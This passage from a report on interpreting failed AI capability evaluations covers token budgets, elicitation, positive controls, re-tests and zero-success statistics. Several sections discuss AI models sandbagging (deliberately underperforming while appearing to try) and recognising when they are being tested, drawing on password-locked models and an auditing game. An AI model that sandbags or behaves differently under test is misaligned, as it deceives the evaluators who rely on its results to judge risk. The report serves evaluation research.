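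| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | – | 50 million | – | All ten rising |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | Three of five rising |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the typical token budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%.

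HealthBench is the clearest case in which the token budget hardly mattered. Every model plateaued within the typical 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. If so, the budget may matter less when testing a model's laboratory advice than when testing its hacking. None of the seven benchmarks tests this directly, and AISI cautions that, based on METR's results, the gains may not extend to all software tasks either.

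#### Why long tasks suffer most

The number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, but the trend implies that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Those are often the ones testers care most about, since a serious attack takes many steps.

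A capable model can fail a test because its token budget is too small. AISI has estimated models' time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon of the best models on cyber tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model can complete ten-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time with 50 million tokens. A model with a 14-hour horizon at that budget has the capability, but would almost certainly appear to lack it in a test capped at 2.5 million.

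The same cap also hides more capability in newer models. In McFadyen and colleagues' comparison, newer models improved on older ones mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. A cap that was ample for last year's model can therefore be too low for this year's, and a tester who reuses last year's estimate of the test's sensitivity will put too much weight on a failure.

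#### Telling whether the budget was the problem

Testers can plot the score against the number of tokens. If the curve is still rising at the token cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is more reassuring, but how reassuring depends on what the score measures. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A plot of completed attacks would therefore have been flat at zero from 1 million to 29 million tokens, and a tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that more tokens wouldn't help. Counting completed steps avoids that mistake, because models make measurable progress long before they finish.

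A model's performance can plateau for different reasons. Two of the five models had stopped improving on The Last Ones by 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped because it had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps and had little room to improve.

Records of failed attempts can also help explain why a model failed. When models learned whether their answers were right, 39% of failed attempts on TerminalBench ended because the model ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% did, and nearly all the other failures ended with the model repeating itself. More tokens could plausibly have made some of the TerminalBench attempts succeed, but a model that keeps repeating itself needs a different fix.

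Testers still have to limit the budget. Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is very high with a tiny budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The budget at the low point is a good guide to what an attacker who watches costs would spend, but testers worried about a government willing to pay a hundred times as much for one success would need a larger one.

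### Methods and grading

How a model uses its tokens can matter as much as how many it has. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each one was right, but only 9 when it didn't.

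Whether testers should give that feedback depends on who they are imitating. A hacker finds out at once whether an exploit has worked, so a cyber test without feedback is harder than a real attack. Someone following a model's advice on a chemical synthesis may not learn for days that a step was wrong, so a test that corrected the model after every answer would be too easy.

Testers also have to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. Splitting the same total budget into ten attempts, and counting a success if any of them worked, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, however, splitting the budget lowered the scores of three of the newest models because no single attempt was long enough, so a method that works best for one generation of models can lower the scores of the next.

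McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they used one simple scaffold and did not adapt it to any benchmark. For a test that has to cover the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues recommend refining the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. They admit that the results can still fall short of what a government could achieve by training the model on a private collection of software flaws.

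Finally, the grader has to recognise a success. This is easy when the model must retrieve a hidden string, and harder when the answer is a page of advice that another language model scores against a checklist. The result also depends on which answer is scored. In McFadyen et al., models that got no feedback sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, especially on HealthBench. Scoring only the first or last answer gave lower results on most benchmarks than scoring the best one. An expert user might pick out the good answer where a novice might not, so the right scoring rule again depends on the capability hypothesis.

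### When the model does not try

A model may fail a test because it refuses to take part, so testers commonly run cyber evaluations with the model's safeguards switched off. Testers can usually see a refusal in the record. Sandbagging is harder to deal with because the model appears to try and fails anyway.

Most causes of failure other than sandbagging become less likely as testers put in more work. Testers can fix a broken server or raise a token cap, and if scores are still rising at the cap, they can at least see that it is a problem. A sandbagging model could produce a flat curve at any budget. Sandbagging may also be more likely in more capable models, since it takes some skill to recognise a test, work out what a good result would lead to and fail convincingly. The test would then be least sensitive for the models whose capabilities matter most.

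To include this in the calculation, let h be the probability that a capable model sandbags. Let s₀ be the sensitivity when the model tries, and s_h the sensitivity when it sandbags, which is above zero because a model may hide its ability badly. The overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

s = (1 − h)s₀ + h·s_h

If a good test has s₀ = 0.9, and h = 0.3 and s_h = 0.1, then s = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The likelihood ratio of a failure rises from 0.10 to 0.34, which makes the failure weaker evidence. It lowers a 30% prior to 13% instead of 4%.

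Once a test catches most of the capable models that try, most of the remaining risk comes from sandbagging. Out of 1,000 models, 300 are capable, of which 90 sandbag and 210 try. The test misses 81 of the 90 and 21 of the 210, and all 700 incapable models fail, so there are 802 failures, 102 of them from capable models. Almost four-fifths of those 102 are sandbagging. If the testers improved their prompts and budgets until they caught every capable model that tries, the posterior probability that a failing model is capable would fall only from 12.7% to 10.4%. If they instead raised s_h, the share of sandbagging models the test catches, from 0.1 to 0.5, it would fall to 8.6%.

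Suppose h, the fraction of models that sandbag, is 5% among barely capable models and 60% among highly capable ones. The same test then has a sensitivity of 0.86 for barely capable models, and a failure divides the odds by about 7. For highly capable models, the sensitivity is 0.42, and a failure divides the odds by only 1.7. After a failure, a developer could be fairly confident that the model isn't barely capable and still know little about whether it is highly capable.

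Running more tests of the same kind may not help. Kaur considers a model that detects that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation. All the failures then have the same cause, so a thousand of them may provide no more evidence than one.

#### Can models recognise tests?

Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models studied could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. Their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

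Size alone doesn't seem to explain this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that among openly available models, recognition improved by only about 0.07 on the same measure for every tenfold increase in size. Training a model to follow instructions made more difference, adding between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. The best of these models scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. So the evidence that more capable models are better at spotting tests is good for the leading commercial models and weaker for others.

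Some models also consider, without being asked, whether they are being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The true share could be higher if the model sometimes recognised a test without putting the thought into words. Those tests examine how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

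None of these figures is an estimate of h, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best, or even try to cheat, which would raise the false-positive rate instead. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked, and assumed that the models answered honestly. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of strategic sandbagging. That judgement is harder to apply to current models because the ability to recognise tests, one of the things sandbagging requires, is now common.

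For now, h has to come largely from judgement, but the experiments described in the next section (password-locked models, auditing games and re-tests) can help estimate s_h. Kaur notes that testers will overestimate the sensitivity if they measure it on a model that cooperates and apply it to one that behaves differently under test. In the example above, they would measure 0.9 when the true figure was 0.66.

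## How can a test's sensitivity be measured?

The most direct way to find out how often a test detects capable models is to run it on a model already known to be capable. Testers call this model a positive control and put it through the same test as the model in question. Medical laboratories similarly run a sample known to contain a virus alongside patients' samples. If the known sample comes back negative, something is wrong with the test, and the patients' negative results mean little.

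Where testers have no control, they can go back to old failures and try harder, or they can ask experts to estimate the sensitivity.

### Positive controls

Kaur argues that a negative result cannot be weighed as evidence without a positive control. Developers routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost none report how often their procedure elicits the capability from these models. Kaur proposes a reporting form that includes this rate, the control used to measure it, and the false-positive rate, since high sensitivity alone does not make a failure informative.

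Testers who have never run a control can still work with a range for the sensitivity s, but that range is a matter of opinion, and a developer with a product to release will tend to choose one that favours release.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. If an expert probes a model a hundred times and adjusts each attempt based on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse this kind of calculation in their own favour by counting the hundred probes separately.

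### From ten campaigns to a likelihood ratio

Suppose ten teams, working separately, each run the full test on a control, and eight of them get it to show the capability. The obvious estimate of s is 0.8, but ten campaigns are not many. The standard exact 95% interval for s runs from 0.44 to 0.975. Below 0.44, eight or more detections in ten would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and above 0.975 the same is true of eight or fewer. With no false positives and a 30% prior, the range looks like this:

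| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 19% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 7.9% |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | 1.1% |

At one end a failure barely halves the odds, and at the other it divides them by 40.

A tester can update on one failure without picking a single value of s from this range. The formula uses the probability that a capable model fails, and when s is uncertain, that probability is the average of 1 − s over all possible values of s, weighted by how plausible each one is. If the tester began by treating every value of s as equally likely, this average is (misses + 1) / (campaigns + 2). Two misses in ten campaigns give 3/12, or 0.25. One failure then lowers a 30% prior to 9.7%. That is a bit higher than the 7.9% in the table because the flat starting assumption lowers the estimate of s from 0.8 to 0.75.

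This average is right only for a single failure. Several failures by the same model need a different calculation because, if the model is capable, each failure is also evidence that s is low.

Under the same rule, a strong claim takes many campaigns to justify. Ten detections in ten campaigns give an average miss rate of 1/12, so even after a perfect record, a failure divides the odds by only 12. Moving from a 50% prior to a 1% posterior means dividing the odds by 99, which would take 97 campaigns without a miss. With 80 detections in 100 campaigns, the interval for s would narrow to between 0.71 and 0.87, and the likelihood ratio to between 0.13 and 0.29.

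### Controls that hide what they can do

To measure sensitivity to sandbagging, testers need a control model that has the capability but underperforms by default. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password, for this purpose. Researchers can measure how close an elicitation method gets, without the password, to the model's performance with it.

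The researchers locked models on writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, explaining mistakes in code, and a toy problem about composing functions. Then they fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information. Training on one group of problems also unlocked others, sometimes even abilities locked with a different password.

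The results were worse without good demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed it but stayed below their own ceiling, however many demonstrations they were given. They also fell short at explaining mistakes in code, even with good reference answers. Testers who had only poor demonstrations but could recognise a good answer could still recover most of the ability by rewarding the model's better attempts, as long as the demonstrations weren't too poor to start from.

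This is a particular worry for dangerous capabilities. Testers can write a sample solution to a programming exercise, but they may be unable to demonstrate an attack that no human expert has managed, and they most need to catch models that could carry out such an attack.

To get a value for s, testers have to fix a pass mark first and then count how many locked models reach it. Knowing that training recovers "most" of the performance isn't enough, because the result also depends on the pass mark. If a locked model scores 80% with its password and training brings it back to 65%, a test with a pass mark of 60% catches it, but raising the pass mark to 70% would make the test miss it.

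### Recovering an ability and spotting that it is hidden

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, underperforming on some tests unless they received a password. The other three didn't, but the red team gave two of those odd behaviors to make them look suspicious. A blue team, which wasn't told which models were sandbagging, had to estimate the probability that each one was. To win, it had to give each sandbagging model at least 90% and each of the others 50% or less.

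The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives the team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
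| Oak | Yes, on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly (Oak). It was also "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. With training, the team classified two models correctly (Cedar and Maple) but got Oak wrong.

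Yet training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team saw this with Cedar, but it ran out of time before training any model on a hacking exercise. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, which didn't change Oak's hacking score. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single solved hacking exercise, and its score rose by 35 percentage points.

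Although its method recovered everything, the blue team did badly at detection because honest models also improve with training. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the blue team wrongly took this as a sign that it had been holding back. Testers can recover an ability by making sure that no model ends up below its real level, but to detect sandbagging they must also tell a model that was hiding something from one that needed practice.

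A test has one sensitivity for detecting a capability and another for detecting that a model is hiding it. The likelihood ratio of a failed elicitation attempt depends on the first. If a model still fails after training on a good demonstration of the task, the relevant sensitivity is how often such training makes a capable model pass. The weight of an auditor's report that a model shows no sign of sandbagging depends on the second, which was poor in this game.

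Taylor and colleagues decline to give quantitative detection rates because they had only one blue team and a total of ten models across a practice game and the final one. The success of training calls for the same caution, since it rests on two recoveries in two attempts. With those results, the rule for averaging 1 − s gives a miss rate of 1/4, so on that evidence alone a failure would divide the odds by four.

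Training on demonstrations can also produce false positives. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but its password raised it by only 13, so some of the gain from training was not hidden ability. On noughts and crosses, one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, including those of honest models, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. If the capability hypothesis concerns what a model can do as released, testers who train it may be measuring a different model.

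Other kinds of training did not do as well. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, improved on most tests after training on almost any one of them, but Oak, which sandbagged narrowly, did not. The transfer between tasks that Greenblatt and colleagues found is therefore unreliable. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues had also recovered locked abilities with a few demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues say that Hofstätter's team also recovered them by training models to stop refusing harmful requests, but this kind of training recovered nothing from Cedar or Oak. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training material much closer to the test.

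Researchers are still looking for methods that need neither demonstrations nor training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests its method on an ordinary locked model and on one designed to be harder to unlock. Its starting point is to write the opening of the model's answer, which recovers part of the hidden ability. It never uses the password, because a tester who knew the password would not need elicitation.

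### How closely does the control resemble the model under test?

A sensitivity measured on Cedar may not hold for models unlike Cedar. Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag to pursue a goal. Training can overwrite a locked model's learned behavior. A model with a goal could perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and continue sandbagging elsewhere. If the testers train it by rewarding good attempts instead of showing it demonstrations, it could fail so consistently that they never see a good attempt to reward.

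In other ways, locked models may be harder to catch. The red team had trained Cedar and Oak when to sandbag, so their written reasoning didn't reveal it. A model that has to work out when to sandbag might show evidence of this in its reasoning. In the practice game, with simpler models, the blue team identified one of the two sandbagging models from transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest ones. The same people, using similar methods, therefore did well or very badly depending on which controls they faced.

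Both sandbagging models in the final game also came from one base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the tests had clear right answers. Testing a new commercial model's advice on laboratory work, for example, would involve a different base model and questions without clear right answers.

Even well-chosen controls have limits, because a control must have the capability and nobody knows whether the model under test has it. Developers can lock a copy of their newest model, which makes the control very similar to the model under test, but they can only lock an ability the model is known to have, such as solving easier hacking exercises. Or they can use a different model that is known to have the dangerous capability, if one exists (newer models can sometimes serve as controls for older ones). A control far above the threshold is also misleading, because it may pass every time on a test that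 would miss half of the models just above the threshold.

Testers can put the doubt about resemblance into the calculation. Suppose eight campaigns out of ten detect the control, so the average miss rate is 0.25, and the testers think there is a 70% chance that the new model, if capable, would behave like the control. Otherwise they expect the test to catch it only 20% of the time. The probability that a capable model fails is then:

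0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.415

A failure lowers a 30% prior to 15%, compared with 9.7% if the control were a perfect stand-in. Even if the testers ran thousands of campaigns on the same control and established that its s was exactly 0.8, the posterior would fall only from 15% to 14%. They would do better to spend the money on a second control that differs from the first.

A control measures only the parts of the test that it uses. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments isolate one cause of failure, which is that the model doesn't show what it can do. They don't test whether a cyber range has a broken server or whether 100 million tokens is enough. A control that runs the entire test, with the same budget, tools and grader, also covers those causes.

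### Going back to earlier failures

Testers who have no control may be able to create one later by using better methods to repeat a test that a model failed. If the model then succeeds, it already had the capability and the original test missed it.

The best-known case began with *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta. One part tested whether language models could exploit flaws in computer-generated programs of about 100 lines. Most models failed to solve the problems completely, and the researchers concluded that more work was needed before models could write exploits on their own.

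Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research group Project Zero, pointed out how the test worked. A model received the whole program and had to reply at once with a string of text that would break it, with no room to reason and no chance to try anything out. Few human experts could work like that. Glazunov and Brand gave the models space to reason, a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter, a debugger, and automatic checking of each answer. They also ran several independent attempts per problem. These are average scores on the buffer-overflow problems, in which the model has to exploit a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory:

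| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Better tools and extra attempts both contributed to this rise, which people often describe as going from 5% to 100% because Meta's own figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was 0.05. With one attempt in both cases, better tools raised the model's score from 0.02 to 0.71, and further attempts accounted for the rest of the increase. Extra attempts alone would not have been enough, because all the points that models earned by repeating the original prompt came from half-solved problems, and Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at around 0.5.

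If a model counts as capable when it scores at least 0.9 with tools and twenty attempts, then two of the four models were capable. The original prompt detected neither, even with twenty attempts. By the rule for averaging 1 − s, zero detections in two capable models give a miss rate of 3/4, so a failure on the original prompt should have lowered the odds that a model was capable by only a quarter.

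Even the re-test produced a score that was too low. Glazunov and Brand's prompt did not mention that the task was to exploit a flaw in the program. When they added a sentence that did, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. On a different set of problems, a score was at first too high. GPT-4 Turbo's score with twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55 after the researchers removed an unintended easy way to crash many of the programs.

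Meta's broader conclusion was probably still true at the time, although the low scores were very poor evidence for it. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work.

A second case concerns RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the model, and 1 matches a human expert's. Anthropic ran four of the tasks before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 and reported a score of 0.24, well below human performance. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, compares the scores for the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). On the same four tasks, Anthropic had measured 0.21 and METR 0.51. This difference of 0.30 between testers was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores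 for the two models.

Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. That may be right, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and warned that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. Neither score is a pass or a failure until someone sets a pass mark. With a mark of 0.4, Anthropic would have missed a capability that METR found, but with a mark of 0.6 the two would have agreed. The case is good evidence that scores can vary a lot between testers, but weaker evidence about the sensitivity of any particular test. In another of Stein-Perlman's examples, Google DeepMind rescored its only test of AI research skills to allow several attempts, and the result rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

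### Why famous reversals mislead

Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking the examples, so they show that bad elicitation happens but can't be used to estimate how often. People usually write about a re-test only if it overturns an earlier result, not if the model fails again.

Imagine that 160 models take a test, and half of them are capable. The test detects 60 of the 80 capable models, so its sensitivity, s, is 0.75. The other 20 capable models and all 80 incapable ones fail. Researchers re-test these 100 models with a better method, which detects 15 of the 20 capable ones. The researchers publish all 15 reversals but only 5 of the 85 repeat failures.

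The test misses 25% of capable models, but a reader of the published record, where 15 of 20 re-tests reversed the original result, may conclude that it misses 75%. Part of the error comes from the absence of the 80 unpublished re-tests. Even with those included, 15 reversals in 100 failures would estimate the posterior, which is the share of *failing* models that are capable. Estimating sensitivity also requires counting the capable models that passed the first time. With the full record, the estimate is 60 detections among 75 models now known to be capable, or 0.80.

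That estimate is slightly too high, because five capable models failed both times and went undetected. Imperfect re-tests therefore make tests look better than they are, which is the opposite of the bias from selective publication. The re-test bias is larger if the re-test shares the faults of the original. For example, a model that sandbagged through the first test will probably sandbag through a longer one.

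A better procedure is to choose which failures to re-test before anyone knows the outcomes, preferably at random, and to publish every result. An independent group should do the re-testing with its own methods. Developers already have the material for this, since every test report on an old model lists failures that somebody could re-test.

### Asking experts

For some capabilities there is no control and no one to run a re-test. No responsible evaluator will train a model to help build a weapon so as to check whether a test would notice. In such cases, the estimate of s has to come from judgement, and a structured procedure can at least make the judgement less arbitrary. (Kaur lists structured expert elicitation among the kinds of evidence whose weight remains to be worked out.)

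In one reasonable procedure, the experts first receive a precise capability hypothesis and the full details of the test. Each expert then privately estimates the probability of each condition that must hold for a capable model to pass, such as a working environment and a sufficient budget. The experts compare their reasons, especially where they disagree most, and privately revise their estimates. A coordinator with no stake in the result combines the revised estimates.

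The way experts' estimates are combined affects how much a failure lowers the probability of the capability. Suppose four experts put the sensitivity at 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and the coordinator has no reason to trust one more than another. The probability that a capable model fails is the average of their miss rates, (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05) / 4, or 0.26, so a failure lowers a 30% prior to 10%. If the coordinator instead averaged the factors by which each expert would divide the odds (2, 3.3, 5 and 20), the result would be 7.6. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.13, which makes the failure look like twice as strong evidence as it is, mainly because of the expert who said 0.95. The most sceptical expert has the most influence on the correct calculation, and dropping the 0.5 as an outlier would lower the posterior to 7%.

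The main weakness of expert estimates is that experts on AI evaluation seldom find out whether they were right. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' game, made up of people who study sandbagging, gave all three honest models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging. The rules may have encouraged the team to exaggerate, since it could win only by giving extreme probabilities. But it also misjudged Yew, which was a copy of a small model it already had and knew to be honest, padded to look bigger. The team expected a stronger model, took Yew's mistakes for deliberate ones, and kept its estimate of sandbagging at 95% to the end. Experts who share a wrong assumption will agree with one another, so averaging their estimates will not correct the error.

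Experts can practise estimating a test's sensitivity on positive controls, where their estimates can be checked. Before each run of a control, the coordinator can ask them how likely the test is to detect it and record their forecasts. If they forecast 90% and the test detects 60% of the controls, their estimates for capabilities that have no control probably need to be lowered too.

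## What do zero successes in many trials show?

How strongly a run of failures counts against a capability depends on how often a capable model would succeed, so the tester needs a value for p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Models with p = 0.9 and p = 0.001 can both do the task, but ten failures almost rule out the first and are very weak evidence against the second.

### When a rare success matters

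A hacker who can retry cheaply needs only a small probability of success per attempt, p. AISI's 50-million-token cyber attempts cost about $10 each on average, so at that price a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts costs about $1,000 per success. A 1% success rate is much less alarming when a novice is following a model's laboratory advice, because each attempt may take weeks.

Heavy use has the same effect as easy retries. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it gives one harmful answer a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small sample misses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, and another model judged the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, with no randomness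 in its choice of words, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Some of these flagged answers may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 on average has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. The experiment also measures lapses in refusal, which differ from lapses in ability.

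### Failures at a known rate

If attempts are independent, a model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that can never succeed fails every time with probability 1. The likelihood ratio of "succeeds at rate p" against "never succeeds" is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ.

The solo claim about Cooling Tower required at least one success in ten attempts. At exactly that rate, ten failures have a ratio of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and lower a 30% prior to 13%. Thirty failures have a ratio of 0.042 and lower it to 1.8%. (This assumes a set-up in which success is possible.)

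For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so the strength of the evidence depends on np, the number of successes the tester would expect at that rate. Suppose a model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts. Attackers who make 10,000 attempts between them have a 63% chance of at least one success, but testers who make 1,000 attempts beforehand have only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

### The rule of three

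Testers can also ask which success rates a run of failures makes implausible. They commonly reject a rate if it would produce that many failures in a row less than 5% of the time. After n failures, the borderline rate p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the borderline rate is about 3/n. After 300 failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%.

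Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials. With ten trials, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

The bound means that at any higher rate, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a success. The probability that the rate is below the bound depends on the prior and need not be 95%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss an X-ray imaging dye that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's rate. Using a prior centred on the old dye's rate, Winkler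 and colleagues find a 95% probability that the new dye's rate is below 0.11%.

### Testing against a threshold

A developer may be able to name an unacceptable success rate, p₀. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) use a one-sided test to decide whether k successes in n trials justify concluding that the true rate is below p₀. If p₀ is 1% and the developer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model at that rate, 299 trials without a success are enough. Ten such trials would rule out only rates above 26%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

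Requiring zero successes also blocks some acceptable models. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials. Allowing a few successes avoids this but requires more trials. For example, to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 1% rate, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, a tester needs 181 trials and clears the model if it succeeds no more than four times.

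A sequential test reduces the number of trials needed by recalculating the likelihood ratio after every trial and stopping once the ratio is extreme enough in either direction. In the same example, the test could clear a model after 72 straight failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

A developer who allows a 5% error on each of ten capabilities has up to a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten. To rule out a success rate of 1% or higher, each capability then needs 528 trials without a success instead of 299.

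### When the rate is unknown

Testers seldom know how often a capable model would succeed. In that case, the probability of n failures is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the possible rates, weighted by how plausible each one is. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the average is:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

Ten failures then divide the odds by 11, and a hundred divide them by 101.

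The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reached an equivalent result in 1932, as Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. He assigned a prior probability k to a rate of exactly zero and spread the rest over the other rates. After n failures, the probability that the rate is zero is (n + 1)k / (nk + 1). Without k, a rate of exactly zero would have a prior probability of zero, and no number of failures could raise it.

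The result can depend heavily on k, the prior probability that the success rate is exactly zero. Suppose a model fails 1,000 trials and its users will then make a million attempts. If k is zero and the tester spreads the prior evenly over all possible success rates, the chance that all million attempts fail is 1,001 / 1,001,001, or 0.1%. If k is 50% and the tester spreads the rest evenly, the chance is 99.9%. The philosopher C. D. Broad published the k = 0 result in 1918. The statistician Harold Jeffreys later called it "preposterous", because it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples.

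For AI models, a substantial k is reasonable if the task includes a step the model cannot do. It is harder to defend when the failures are refusals, because a model that samples its words gives almost any short text some small probability.

Treating every non-zero rate as equally plausible is also a strong assumption, because it puts half the probability on rates above 50%, which a few failures are enough to rule out. The table gives the likelihood ratio against "never" under that assumption and three others. The two averages in the middle rows use priors that favour rates near zero.

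| Success rate, if capable | 10 failures | 100 failures | 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally plausible | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Unknown, averaging 10% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| Unknown, averaging 1% | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Exactly 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

A thousand failures without a success almost rule out a model that succeeds exactly 1% of the time. If the success rate is unknown but averages 1%, the same failures divide the odds that the model has the capability by only 11, because each failure is also evidence that the rate is low, and a model with a very low rate could easily fail a thousand times.

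Winkler and colleagues found that even priors meant to express ignorance can give very different results. After ten trials without an event, the 95% credible upper bound on the event rate can be anywhere from nearly zero to 24%, depending on the prior. They recommend choosing a prior that reflects what the analyst actually believes. Including a minimum success rate in the capability hypothesis also helps, because it removes rates too low for any feasible test to exclude. If a capable model's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 100%, ten failures in ten trials give a likelihood ratio of 0.03 for the capability hypothesis against the hypothesis that the model never succeeds.

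### What a clean benchmark shows

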